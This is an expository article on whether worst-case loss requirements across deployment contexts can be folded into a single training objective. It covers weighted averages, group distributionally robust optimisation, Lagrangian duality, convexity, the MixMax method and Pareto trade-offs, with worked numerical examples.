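# Can worst-case guarantees across deployment contexts be folded into one training objective?

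## What it would mean to fold many requirements into one objective

Training a machine-learning model means adjusting its parameters to minimise one number, usually the average error over the training data. The people who deploy the model often want it to work well in every setting, because excellent results in one do not make up for bad results in another. A speech recogniser, for example, should work for every accent, and a diagnostic tool should work in every hospital that buys it. The question is whether a developer can express this requirement as a single number to minimise, so that ordinary training can satisfy it. Statisticians and optimisation theorists worked on versions of this question long before neural networks became important, and machine-learning researchers have since given answers that appear to contradict each other.

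### How an average hides a bad context

A loss $\ell(\theta; x, y)$ measures how badly the model with parameters $\theta$ does on one example, an input $x$ whose correct answer is $y$. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. A context is one setting in which the model must work, and a probability distribution $D_k$ over examples represents it. (Papers also say group, domain, source or subpopulation.) The context loss is the model's expected loss there:

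$$L_k(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_k}[\ell(\theta; x, y)]$$

Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation, or ERM: pick the parameters with the smallest average loss over the training examples. If context $k$ supplies a share $p_k$ of those examples then, sampling error aside, ERM solves

$$\min_\theta \sum_k p_k L_k(\theta)$$

A context with a small share has little effect on this sum. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds by placing photographs of birds on new backgrounds, with waterbirds mostly on water and landbirds mostly on land. Of the 4,795 training images, 56 show a waterbird on land. A model that got all 56 wrong would lose about 1.2 percentage points of accuracy over the training set. A standard image classifier trained with ERM reached 97.3% accuracy on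 test images overall and 60.0% on its worst combination of bird and background. On photographs of celebrities, where the task was to tell blond hair from dark, the corresponding accuracies were 94.8% and 41.1%.

*Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias* (Słowik and Bottou, 2021) gives a cleaner case, in which a linear classifier is trained on two subpopulations whose classes have different boundaries. ERM gets 97% of the majority right and 58% of the minority. Minimising the larger of the two losses, with the same kind of model, gives 83% and 82%. This raises the unweighted mean of the two accuracies from 77.5% to 82.5%, but the ERM model still classifies more people correctly if the majority makes up more than about 63% of the population. The problem is the choice of objective, since ERM did find a good average.

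### The requirements as formulas

The worst-case loss of a model is its largest context loss, and the worst-case requirement is to make that as small as possible:

$$\min_\theta \max_k L_k(\theta)$$

Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020) study this standard in *Minimax Group Fairness*, where the contexts are groups of people. They prefer it to the more familiar requirement of equal error rates across groups, because a developer can equalize error rates by making the model worse on the easy groups without helping the hard ones. Learning theorists have a version called multi-distribution learning, in which a learner draws samples from $k$ unknown distributions to find one predictor that does well on all of them (*Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling*, 2025).

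A bound on the worst-case loss over the listed contexts also holds for any mixture of them. If a proportion $q_k$ of examples comes from context $k$, the model's loss on the mixture is $\sum_k q_k L_k(\theta)$. This average cannot exceed the largest $L_k(\theta)$, and equals it when every example comes from the worst context. Sagawa and colleagues use this fact to replace a maximum over infinitely many mixtures with a maximum over a short list of contexts. A developer who has bounded the loss in every context therefore doesn't need to forecast the mix of users.

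Most real requirements have a third form. A regulator or a customer states a level $t_k$ for each context, and the model must satisfy

$$L_k(\theta) \le t_k \quad \text{for every } k$$

This threshold requirement looks like a list of separate demands, but it reduces to a worst-case problem in two steps. A given model meets all the thresholds exactly when none of the differences $L_k(\theta) - t_k$ is positive, which is to say when the largest of them is at most zero. Some available model therefore meets them all exactly when

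$$\min_\theta \max_k \big(L_k(\theta) - t_k\big) \le 0$$

A model's excess in a deployment context is its loss there minus the highest loss that counts as acceptable, so a model is acceptable everywhere if its largest excess is zero or less. The separate requirements then become one worst-case objective, which is to minimize the largest excess (assuming the minimum exists, as it does for any finite collection of models). Training can stop at the first model whose largest excess is zero or less, even if that model does not reach the minimum. If the minimum is positive, no available model is acceptable everywhere, and the minimum is the smallest amount by which all the thresholds would have to rise together for one to qualify.

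Słowik and Bottou subtract constants in this way. They call them calibration constants and say that choosing them amounts to describing which outcomes are acceptable. The algebra doesn't determine how to choose the constants, or which model to use when several are acceptable. To choose among acceptable models, Diana and colleagues minimise the average loss over the whole population while holding every group's loss below a common bound $\gamma$. They do this because a small increase in $\gamma$ sometimes greatly reduces overall error.

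### Three senses of "one objective"

Whether all this fits into one objective depends on what the phrase means, and authors use it in at least three ways.

A single objective can mean any function that gives each model one number. In this sense the answer is trivially yes, because the maximum loss across contexts is such a function. A developer can compute $\max_k L_k(\theta)$, or the version with thresholds subtracted, and try to reduce it by gradient descent. But the maximum is not an average over examples, so the usual method of estimating the gradient from a small random batch is not enough. The training procedure also has to track which context is currently worst.

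More often people mean a weighted average with fixed weights,

$$\sum_k w_k L_k(\theta), \qquad w_k \ge 0,$$

where the developer settles the weights before training. ERM is the case $w_k = p_k$. The question is then whether weights exist for which the minimiser meets the requirement, and the attraction is obvious, since a developer could leave the training code alone and just change how often each context appears in the data.

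Even when suitable weights exist, someone has to find them. Cortes, Gonzalvo and colleagues (2020), in *Agnostic Learning with Multiple Objectives*, use the example of machine translation, where researchers score the output by several measures, including BLEU, which counts matching runs of words, and METEOR, which also credits synonyms. The task doesn't determine how much weight each measure should get. Cortes and colleagues therefore propose minimising the largest weighted average over a set $\Lambda$ of possible weights. This family of objectives ranges from the ordinary weighted average, when $\Lambda$ contains only one choice of weights, to the worst case, when it contains every choice of non-negative weights that sum to one. The paper's objectives are different measures on the same data, whereas contexts are the same measure on different data, but the algebra is identical.

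Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) make the related point in *Position* that a threshold has the same units as the loss, and a finished model either meets it or does not. A weight is a rate of exchange between one loss and another. An auditor can test whether a model makes at most 5% errors in the third hospital, but giving that hospital a weight of 0.4 doesn't specify a result to test. A developer who lowers the weight to 0.3 has relaxed the requirement in a way that can pass for routine tuning. In the paper's example, a network must have at least half its parameters equal to zero, and finding a penalty coefficient that produced roughly that level took seven complete training runs.

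The third meaning comes from reinforcement learning, where an agent follows a policy (a rule for choosing actions) and collects a numerical reward at each step. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) ask when one reward function can express a task. They note that "express" could mean only that the desired policy is optimal under the reward. That requirement is almost trivial, because every policy that picks a definite action based only on the current state is optimal under some reward. They instead require the reward to rank all policies in the same order as the task does, because training in a complex environment seldom finds the optimal policy, and so the reward also needs to compare mediocre policies correctly.

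Two of the paper's rankings correspond closely to the requirements above. Let $J_i(\pi)$ be the expected total of reward $i$ under policy $\pi$, where higher is better. MaxMin ranks policies by their smallest $J_i$, which is the worst-case requirement with the signs flipped. MaxSat ranks them by how many of the $J_i$ reach a stated threshold. The paper's first theorem is that if any single reward reproduces such a ranking, then some weighted sum of the original rewards does too, so looking for a reward outside the weighted sums gains nothing.

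Much of the disagreement in this literature comes from an author answering one of these questions while the reader has another in mind. A few models are enough to show that the answers differ.

### An example with three models

Suppose training can produce exactly three models, A, B and C, for use in two contexts. The last three columns give the weighted average when context 1 has weight $w$ and context 2 has weight $1-w$.

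| Model | Loss in context 1 | Loss in context 2 | Worst case | $w=0.25$ | $w=0.5$ | $w=0.75$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

B has the best worst case by a wide margin. If the threshold is 0.50 in both contexts, B is also the only acceptable model, because its largest excess is −0.05, against +0.20 for A and for C. Minimizing the largest excess therefore selects B, but minimizing a weighted average never does. The average for A is $0.70 - 0.60w$ and the average for C is $0.10 + 0.60w$. These add up to 0.80, so one of them is always 0.40 or less, while B stays at 0.45 whatever the weights.

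If we add a fourth model, D, with losses (0.35, 0.35), equal weights give it the lowest average of the four, 0.35, and it also has the best worst case. Minimising the equally weighted average therefore selects the right model, but it still ranks the others wrongly. By worst case the order is D, then B, then A and C tied, whereas equal weights put B last. No other fixed weights correct this, because either A or C always has a lower weighted average than B. If training reliably arrives at D, the ranking of the other models doesn't matter. If it stops short and the developer has to choose among A, B and C, the weighted average favours a model that fails badly in one context. Skalse and Abate are worried about this situation.

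The maximum can also give an odd result when no model can meet every threshold. If both thresholds for the three models are set at 0.30, B misses each by 0.15, while A meets one and misses the other by 0.40. B still ranks best under the maximum, although it meets neither threshold, while a MaxSat ranking puts A and C above it. Neither ranking is wrong, because the original requirement did not specify what to do if no model could satisfy it.

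### The attainable set and randomised models

No choice of weights selects B, as a plot of the models' losses shows. Each model is a point whose coordinates are its losses in the two contexts, and the attainable set is the three points A (0.10, 0.70), B (0.45, 0.45) and C (0.70, 0.10). Models with the same weighted average lie on a straight line, and the weights set its slope. Minimising the average means sliding that line as far towards the origin as it can go while still touching the set. B lies beyond the segment joining A to C, as seen from the origin, and the segment's midpoint is (0.40, 0.40), so the line always stops at A or C. The worst-case objective has right-angled contours, so minimising it means growing a square outwards from a corner at the origin until it touches the set. It first does so at B, when its side reaches 0.45.

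A set is convex if it contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points. Three isolated points do not form a convex set, which is why the weights fail. Only the side of the set facing the origin matters, so the weights can work if the set becomes convex once we add every point that is worse than some attainable one. In general, a fixed weighted sum can reach only the part of the trade-off curve that lies on its convex envelope, as Ramirez and colleagues put it for penalties. The problem also arises without hand-picked numbers. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) shows that weighted sums can miss some of the best trade-offs even in two-layer linear networks, which are about the mildest departure from convexity that a neural network can make.

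Diana and colleagues fill in the gaps by allowing randomised models, which are probability distributions over ordinary models, and judging them by expected loss. If a developer tosses a fair coin and uses A on heads and C on tails, the expected loss is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.40 in context 1 and, by symmetry, 0.40 in context 2. This is lower than B's loss in both contexts. By varying the odds and the models in the draw, a developer can reach every point in the filled triangle with corners A, B and C, which is a convex set.

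Even so, the coin minimises the weighted average only at $w = 0.5$, where A, C and every mixture of the two tie at 0.40. A training run with exactly the right weights could therefore return plain A, with its 0.70 in context 2. Theorems in this area often establish only that some minimiser meets the requirement, not that every minimiser does.

What an expected loss means for the people in a context depends on how often the coin is tossed. If the software tosses it for every query, someone in context 2 who sends many queries will see an average loss near 0.40. If the developer tosses it once and ships the chosen model, one of the two contexts has a loss of 0.70 for as long as the product lasts. Either way, each model in the draw exceeds the 0.50 threshold in at least one context. B has a higher expected loss than the coin toss, but it is the only single model here that stays within the threshold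 in both contexts.

### Where researchers divide

One position is that a suitably weighted average is enough, so the main task is choosing the mix of training data. A second is that no fixed weighted average or single reward can replace the worst-case requirement in general. A third is that the objective should be the maximum loss over contexts, trained as a game in which the contexts' weights keep shifting towards whichever context is doing worst. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) is the best-known method of this kind.

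These are less opposed than they sound. Sagawa and colleagues offer something for each of them in a single paper. They prove that suitable weights exist when the losses are convex, give a counterexample with two data points when they are not, and present an algorithm that adjusts the weights during training. Słowik and Bottou likewise find merit on both sides of the dispute over whether biased data or biased algorithms are to blame for unfair models, provided that each side states its conditions. The most important condition is convexity.

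## The case that a well-chosen weighted average is enough

If the context losses are convex, there is always a fixed set of weights for which the worst-case optimum also minimises the weighted average. The worst-case problem then reduces to choosing how to mix the data. Supporters of this view add that little changes for neural networks, whose losses are not convex. The convex result is a theorem with a short proof, but the claim about neural networks depends on assumptions about large networks.

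### From a maximum to a set of weights

A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. The squared-error loss of linear regression is convex in the model's parameters. So is the cross-entropy loss of logistic regression, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct answer.

To get rid of the maximum, add a slack variable $s$ that must lie at or above every context loss, and make $s$ as small as possible:

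$$\min_{\theta,\,s}\; s \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_k(\theta) \le s \;\text{ for every } k$$

For a given model, the smallest permitted $s$ is its largest context loss, so this is the same worst-case problem. Next, replace each constraint by a charge. A multiplier $w_k \ge 0$ is the price per unit by which $L_k(\theta)$ exceeds $s$, and adding the charges to $s$ gives the Lagrangian:

$$s + \sum_k w_k\big(L_k(\theta) - s\big) \;=\; \sum_k w_k L_k(\theta) + \Big(1 - \sum_k w_k\Big)s$$

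Nothing restricts $s$ any more. If the multipliers add up to anything other than 1, moving $s$ far enough in one direction sends the whole expression to minus infinity. Only multipliers that sum to 1 are of any use, and for those the last term disappears. What remains is a weighted average of the context losses, with the multipliers as weights. The dual problem is to choose the weights that make the lowest achievable average as high as possible:

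$$\max_{w}\,\min_\theta \sum_k w_k L_k(\theta), \qquad w_k \ge 0,\; \sum_k w_k = 1$$

The inner minimisation is ordinary training on a mixture in which context $k$ supplies a share $w_k$ of the examples.

The value of the dual problem can never exceed the best worst-case loss, whatever the shape of the losses, because a model's weighted average is never above its largest loss. Convexity makes the two values equal. (Duality theory also asks for one point where every constraint holds with room to spare, and any model with a large enough $s$ will do.) Let $\theta^*$ be a worst-case optimum and $w^*$ the best weights. Then

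$$\min_\theta \sum_k w^*_k L_k(\theta) \;\le\; \sum_k w^*_k L_k(\theta^*) \;\le\; \max_k L_k(\theta^*)$$

and the two ends are the same number, so both inequalities are equalities. The left one means that $\theta^*$ minimises the weighted average. The right one means that only contexts that tie for worst have positive weight.

Subtracting a threshold $t_k$ from each loss adds a constant, $-\sum_k w_k t_k$, to the inner problem. The model can't affect that constant, so the developer still trains on a weighted average, although the right weights will usually be different.

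Sagawa and colleagues prove a more general version as their Proposition 1. They assume that the loss on each example is continuous and convex in the parameters, and that the set of allowed parameters is convex and compact (closed and bounded). The set of distributions the developer wants to guard against must also be convex and compact. Then, for any worst-case optimum $\theta^*$, this set contains a distribution $Q^*$ on which $\theta^*$ minimises the expected loss. With a finite list of contexts, the set consists of all their mixtures, and $Q^*$ is the mixture with weights $w^*$.

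As in the three-model example, training may return a minimiser other than $\theta^*$. If every context loss is strictly convex, there is only one minimiser and this cannot happen. Otherwise, a context with zero weight can end up with a high loss. Take a model with two parameters, $x$ and $y$, and losses $L_1 = 1 + x^2$ and $L_2 = y^2$. The best worst-case loss is 1, and the dual weights are 1 and 0, because the loss in context 2 can be brought below 1 without affecting context 1. Training on context 1 alone sets $x$ to 0 and leaves $y$ at its initial value. If $y$ starts at 10, the loss in context 2 is 100. Any positive weight on context 2 fixes this example, and a sensible developer would keep some data from every context whatever the dual weights are.

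### An example with two parabolas

Suppose a model has one parameter $x$ and works in two contexts, with losses

$$L_1 = x^2, \qquad L_2 = 4(x-1)^2$$

The best value of $x$ is 0 for context 1 and 1 for context 2. If context 1 has weight $w$, setting the derivative of the weighted average to zero gives $x = 4(1-w)/(4-3w)$.

| Weight on context 1 | Best $x$ | $L_1$ | $L_2$ | Worst case | Weighted average |
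|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.800 | 0.640 | 0.160 | 0.640 | 0.400 |
| 0.60 | 0.727 | 0.529 | 0.298 | 0.529 | 0.436 |
| 2/3 | 0.667 | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.444 |
| 0.80 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.400 |

Equal weights favour context 2, whose loss rises four times as steeply. Weights of 2/3 on context 1 and 1/3 on context 2 bring both losses to 4/9 (about 0.444). This is the minimax solution, because a smaller $x$ would raise the loss in context 2 and a larger $x$ would raise it in context 1.

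The last column peaks at the same weights, as the dual problem requires. Every number in it is also a lower bound on any model's worst-case loss. Suppose a customer demands a loss of at most 0.35 in both contexts. The equal-weight run has an average loss of 0.40, the lowest any $x$ can reach, so no model can meet the demand. A developer can learn this without knowing the right weights. The bound also holds for nonconvex losses, but it requires the true minimum of the weighted average, which is hard to certify for a neural network.

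The weight of 2/3 cannot be derived from the sizes of the datasets. Someone who balanced the data would choose equal weights and leave context 1 with a loss of 0.64. Finding 2/3 requires equalising the two losses or maximising the last column, and doing either solves the worst-case problem. Sagawa and colleagues make the same argument against reweighting. The right weights depend on $\theta^*$, so finding them is no easier than running group DRO. They also tried the shortcut of sampling every group equally often. On MultiNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, equal sampling gave a worst-group accuracy of 64.8%, compared with 66.4% for ordinary training and 77.7% for group DRO.

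Finite data make the weights even harder to determine. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Analysis of Conditional Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Cross-Entropy Loss*, study classifiers trained with convex losses on several labelled sources and then applied to an unlabelled target. In a simulation with two sources, they varied the first source's share of the data from 10% to 90%. The worst-case loss of a model trained on the pooled data changed with the share, while two worst-case methods stayed stable. But the estimated weights can be unstable when the sources are very similar, and they can reach a boundary when one source dominates. In both situations the fitted model may not follow a normal distribution even in large samples, so standard confidence intervals fail and they construct others.

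The choice of weights matters less when the sources are similar, at least for the loss. If two context losses never differ by more than 0.01, minimising any weighted average of them gives a worst-case loss within 0.01 of the best possible. Unstable weights matter more to someone who wants to interpret them or the fitted coefficients than to someone who only needs the model to work.

### Local minima and infinite families of contexts

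Neural networks have non-convex losses, and training typically finds a local minimum at best. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) prove a weaker result that still applies. Under differentiability and some technical conditions on the constraints, a minimiser of the worst-case loss is a stationary point (a point of zero gradient) of some weighted sum of the context losses. They intended this as a criticism, arguing that if minimising the worst case amounts to reweighting the training environments, the resulting model will rely on the same misleading correlations as one trained on any other average of them.

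Słowik and Bottou remove the technical conditions on the constraints, and the proof of their Theorem 1 shows where the weights come from. Let $\theta^*$ be a local minimum of the worst-case loss over finitely many contexts, with differentiable losses. If no weighted average of the context losses' gradients at $\theta^*$ is zero, a plane separates the set of these averages from the origin. A small step in some direction then lowers every context loss, and so lowers the largest, which contradicts $\theta^*$ being a local minimum. Some weighted average of the gradients must therefore be zero, and its weights define the mixture.

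We can check this with the parabolas. At $x = 2/3$, the slopes are $4/3$ for context 1 and $-8/3$ for context 2, so weights of 2/3 and 1/3 make them cancel. Because the weights are chosen to cancel the slopes, they depend on how steep the losses are at the solution, not on how many examples each context has.

Their Theorem 2 extends the result to infinite families of contexts. For example, an image classifier that should withstand every invisible alteration of its inputs has one context for each way of altering the images. The extra condition is tightness, which means that for any small $\varepsilon$, a single compact region contains at least $1-\varepsilon$ of the probability under every distribution in the family. Without it, the mixtures can keep spreading out without converging to any distribution, as happens with equal mixtures of bell curves over an ever-wider interval. Images satisfy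 the condition automatically because pixel values are bounded. The theorem also needs the gradients to be bounded and to vary smoothly. Under these conditions, the worst-case solution is a stationary point on some distribution that is either a mixture of the family's members or a limit of such mixtures.

Słowik and Bottou raise, and largely reject, the idea that collecting the right images would eliminate adversarial examples. Their reason is that the right distribution depends on which alterations the developer counted as invisible, so a different list of alterations needs a different dataset.

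In *On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing*, Słowik and Bottou (2022) claim that for each worst-case problem there is a data distribution such that learning that distribution is equivalent to solving the problem. This is the strongest form of the case for training on a fixed mixture, but it goes further than the two theorems do. A stationary point can be a maximum of the weighted loss, in which case training on the mixture moves away from it, and for some non-convex losses no weights work.

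To bridge the gap, Słowik and Bottou appeal to the shape of the losses that large networks meet during training. Measured along training paths, the loss is close to flat in most directions and curves clearly upward in a few, with only weak downward curvature. A worst-case solution in such a region should also be close to a minimum of the mixture loss. They acknowledge that a definitive statement would need more evidence and a formal framework. Their other argument concerns the simplest algorithm that shifts weight towards the worst context, which adds another copy of that context's examples to the training set in each round. If this method converges, its solution must be a local minimum for the dataset it has built. In practice, then, reweighting could also have found the worst-case solutions that this method finds.

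### From parameters to functions

The other way to defend the weighted average is to consider a model's outputs instead of its parameters. Suppose a model multiplies its input by $a$ and then by $b$, and the correct output equals the input. Both $(a,b) = (1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ are perfect, but their midpoint, $(0,0)$, always outputs zero, so the loss is not convex in the parameters. However, the two perfect models compute the same function, so averaging their outputs still gives the correct answer.

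This works generally for losses that are convex in the model's output, such as squared error, or cross-entropy as a function of the predicted probabilities. If a model averages the outputs of two others, its loss in every context is at most the average of their losses. If that model also belongs to the available class, the argument from convexity applies again. *Minimax Pareto Fairness* (2020) uses this kind of convexity to show that varying the weights can trace out the whole curve of best trade-offs between groups, even when the parameter space is highly non-convex.

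Thudi and Maddison (2024), in *MixMax*, develop the idea into a training method. They let the model be any function whose outputs stay within a fixed bound, and assume a finite list of contexts and a bounded, continuous loss that is convex in the output. They prove a minimax theorem showing that, for some mixture of the contexts, a function that minimises the loss on that mixture is also worst-case optimal. The set of bounded functions isn't compact in the usual senses, so they use Sion's version of the minimax theorem, which needs only one of the two sets, functions or mixtures, to be compact. The set of mixtures is compact because there are finitely many contexts.

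The theorem also identifies the right mixture, which is the one with the highest Bayes error. The Bayes error of a distribution is the lowest expected loss any function can achieve on it, and it remains because the same input can have different correct answers. To see why this mixture is the right one, take the best function for some mixture, then slightly raise the weight of context $k$ and lower the others in proportion. The best function changes a little, but since it was already at a minimum, this change has no first-order effect on the expected loss. The Bayes error therefore rises if the function's loss in context $k$ is above its average over the mixture. When the Bayes error is at its highest, no such shift can raise it further, so no context has a loss above the average. Any function with a lower worst-case loss would have an average loss on this mixture below the Bayes error, which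 is impossible.

For example, suppose the model sees the same input in both contexts, and the correct answer is "yes" 90% of the time in context 1 and 20% of the time in context 2. Training on equal shares leads to a predicted probability of 55%, with cross-entropy losses of 0.618 and 0.758. The mixture with the highest Bayes error has weights 3/7 and 4/7, which makes "yes" and "no" equally common. The model then predicts 50% and has a loss of 0.693 in each context. This is the lowest possible worst-case loss, but it is no better than random guessing. Thudi and Maddison's method also produced random guessing in a simulation with two mirror-image contexts. No choice of weights can bring the loss below 0.693 in both contexts, so a developer who needs that has to give the model some input that distinguishes them.

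Finding this mixture means maximising a concave function, so a method that keeps climbing cannot get stuck on a lower peak. For cross-entropy, the Bayes error is the average entropy of the answer given the input, and for squared error it is the average variance. Mixing contexts never brings either below the weighted average of its values in the separate contexts. For example, a context where the answer is always "yes" and one where it is always "no" each have zero entropy, while an equal mixture of them has one bit. The Bayes error is concave for other losses too, because the average loss of a fixed function is linear in the weights, and the minimum of any collection of linear functions is concave. Cross-entropy and squared error have the advantage of a formula for the best function on a mixture, which gives a way to compute the gradient.

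### The MixMax algorithm and its experiments

Let $f_k$ be the best model for context $k$ alone, and $p_k(x)$ the density of input $x$ in that context. The best model for the mixture with weights $w$ is

$$f_w(x) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, p_k(x)\, f_k(x)}{\sum_k w_k\, p_k(x)}$$

MixMax uses the formula as follows:

1. Train a separate model on each context as a stand-in for $f_k$. If the inputs have different distributions in different contexts, estimate each $p_k$ as well.
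2. Start with equal weights, combine the models with the formula, and compute the weighted average loss of the combination.
3. Multiply each weight by the exponential of a step size times the gradient for that weight, and rescale so that the weights sum to 1. Repeat (10 or 20 rounds were enough in most of the experiments).
4. Train a new model on the resulting mixture, or use the combined model directly.

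Training a separate model on each context's data takes about as much compute in total as training one model on all the data. The method also works for models without a fixed set of parameters to differentiate, such as boosted decision trees, for which Thudi and Maddison knew of no earlier group DRO method other than balancing the data. *Distributionally Robust Learning for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2023) also builds its robust predictor by combining models fitted separately to each source.

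The first experiments used very small transformers, the type of network behind language models. These modeled sequences of four symbols from three Markov chains, random processes in which each symbol depends only on the one before. Over 15 trials, the MixMax weights gave a lower worst-chain loss than equal weights, the average weights from a group DRO run, or DoReMi, a method for choosing language-model training data. They came close to the weights computed from the true probabilities, and their advantage grew as the chains became less alike. The combined MixMax model also beat the model trained by group DRO. These conditions favor MixMax, since a tiny network can learn the processes almost perfectly and there are no inputs whose density needs estimating.

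The second set used XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees, on census records (predicting income, with groups by race or by sex) and on the attribute labels of the CelebA photographs (predicting "attractive", with groups by the labels "young" or "pale skin"). Thudi and Maddison removed features to make the groups conflict more, for twelve settings in all, and compared MixMax with balanced data over five random splits. Worst-group accuracy clearly improved in three settings:

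| Setting | Separate model per group | Balanced data | MixMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income by sex, 1 feature | 62.8% | 56.5% | 58.1% |
| CelebA by "young", 10 features | 68.3% | 62.5% | 64.8% |
| CelebA by "young", 5 features | 63.4% | 53.8% | 57.0% |

The MixMax paper's introduction puts the method's relative gains over training on balanced data at 2.3% to 5.9%, while its results section gives 2.8%, 3.7% and 5.9% in three settings. These gains are 1.6, 2.3 and 3.2 percentage points, and the smallest is less than one standard deviation of the MixMax results in that setting. In the other nine settings, the two methods finished within half a point of each other, usually because balanced data already did nearly as well as separate models for each group. An exception was predicting income from one feature with groups defined by race, where separate models reached 60.0% and both methods stayed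 at 53.7%.

The guarantee assumes that the model class can fit any function and that training finds the best one. A large enough network can approximate almost any function, but training on a finite dataset may not find it. With perfect models and exact input densities, the combined model and the retrained model would coincide, but in the XGBoost results for income by sex with all features, the combined model reached 76.6% and the retrained model reached 81.1%. Inputs with many dimensions make this worse, because their densities are very hard to estimate. Thudi and Maddison name that as the main technical limitation, though it doesn't affect models that generate text from scratch, which have no separate input.

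Imperfect models may still produce good weights. In *MixMin*, Thudi, Rovers and colleagues (2025) use the same trick to choose a training mixture for one target task instead of the worst case. They prove that if the trained model is always within $\varepsilon$ of the best function, the extra loss from using their weights is at most proportional to $\varepsilon$. They then chose weights for a language model with 410 million parameters, using small models that took 0.15% of its training compute. Although the small models were poor predictors even in combination, the resulting mixtures reduced the larger model's loss by 1% to 5% on four targets.

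A similar bound holds for the worst case if the trained model is close to the best function in each context separately. Being close on average over the mixture is not enough. If a context has a weight of 0.01, an extra loss of 1 there adds only 0.01 to the average, so a model of limited capacity can do badly in that context with little increase in its average loss. A developer who relies on the weights therefore still has to measure the loss in every context after training.

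## Why the weighted average fails when losses are not convex, and what bending the losses repairs

When losses are not convex, there may be no weighting of the data that leads to the model with the lowest worst-case loss, even if every training example gets its own weight. One repair is to apply a curved function to each context's loss before adding the losses. Minimizing this sum can produce models that no weighted average can, but the sum is harder to estimate from small batches.

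### A counterexample with two data points

Sagawa and colleagues use two equally likely data points, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and a model with one parameter $\theta$ between 0 and 1. At the worst-case optimum $\theta^*$, the larger of the two losses is 0.6. But if $z_1$ has at least half the weight, the weighted average is lowest at $\theta_1$, where the larger loss is 1.0. If $z_2$ has more weight, the minimum is at $\theta_2$, where the larger loss is also 1.0, so no weighting leads to $\theta^*$.

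The arithmetic is the same as in the three-model example. Suppose both points have a loss of 0.6 at $\theta^*$, so their average is 0.6 under any weights. At $\theta_1$ the loss on $z_2$ is 1.0. If the loss on $z_1$ is below 0.2, the equally weighted average is below 0.6, and it falls further as $z_1$ gains weight. Here $\theta$ varies continuously, so the failure doesn't come from having only a few models to choose from.

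### A worst-case optimum at the top of a hill

Under mild conditions, a worst-case optimum is a stationary point of some mixture loss, as the previous section explained. Słowik and Bottou give an example in which that stationary point is a maximum. A model has one parameter $x$, and its losses in two contexts are

$$L_1 = \tanh(1+x) + \varepsilon x^2, \qquad L_2 = \tanh(1-x) + \varepsilon x^2$$

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. The small term $\varepsilon x^2$ is there only to give each loss a minimum. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the values are:

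| $x$ | $L_1$ | $L_2$ | Worst case | Equally weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2.76 | −0.87 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.49 |
| 2.76 | 1.08 | −0.87 | 1.08 | 0.10 |

The worst-case loss is lowest at $x = 0$. The two losses have slopes of 0.42 and −0.42 there, so only equal weights cancel them. But both curves bend downwards there, so their average does too, and $x = 0$ is a local maximum of the mixture loss. Even a tiny perturbation makes training on the mixture move towards 2.76 or −2.76, where one of the contexts has a loss of 1.08.

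Słowik and Bottou doubt that this situation arises often in large networks, because downward curvature along their training paths is weak. They base this on measurements that Sagun and colleagues, including Bottou, published in 2018, and call it "a safe bet" that extra parameters often fix the problem. But the measurements describe points that ordinary training reaches, and the worst-case optimum may not be one of them. Also, a point with even weak downward curvature is not a minimum, so training still leaves it, only more slowly.

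They add that an algorithm that keeps adding weight to the worst context would also miss such a point. In the example, the model might first settle at $x = 2.76$, where context 1 is worse. The algorithm then adds weight to context 1 until that valley disappears and the model drops into the valley on the other side, where context 2 is worse. The model never stops at $x = 0$, so the algorithm does no better here than a fixed mixture for a developer who needs both losses below 0.8. Taking small steps to reduce whichever loss is currently larger does reach $x = 0$, because the larger loss slopes down towards that point from both sides.

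### Which trade-offs weights can reach

A model is Pareto optimal if no other model is at least as good in every context and better in at least one. The losses of all Pareto optimal models form the Pareto front. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* determines how much of this front can be reached by minimizing weighted sums of the losses, for a network with two linear layers. All $k$ tasks share the first layer, and each has its own output weights. Each task is to predict a different quantity from the same inputs, so tasks correspond only loosely to contexts.

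The width of the shared layer matters most. If it has at least $k$ units, every task can reach its best loss at once, so the front shrinks to a single point, and minimising the average with any positive weights reaches it. The same is true of nonlinear networks that are wide enough. This supports Słowik and Bottou's remedy, at least for training loss. But if one model is best on every task, minimising the maximum loss has no advantage over minimising the average.

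With a single shared unit, the tasks compete, and whether weighted sums can reach the whole Pareto front depends on how the tasks' best predictions correlate. Output weights can be negative, so the network can fit a task and its negative equally well. Weighted sums reach the whole front if the developer can flip the signs of some tasks so that no two tasks' best predictions are negatively correlated. Under some technical assumptions, they reach it only in that case.

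Suppose three tasks have best predictions of the same size, with a correlation of −0.1 between each pair. Flipping one task makes two of the correlations positive but leaves the third negative, so the condition fails. A balanced model with a single unit can capture 35.2% of the squared size of every task's best prediction. Equal weights favour a model that captures 36.7% on average but at most 18.3% for the task it captures least. No other weights select the balanced model, because under any weights some model has a weighted average of at least 36.7%, which is higher than the balanced model's 35.2%. If the correlations were all +0.1, equal weights would select the balanced model, which would capture 40% for each task.

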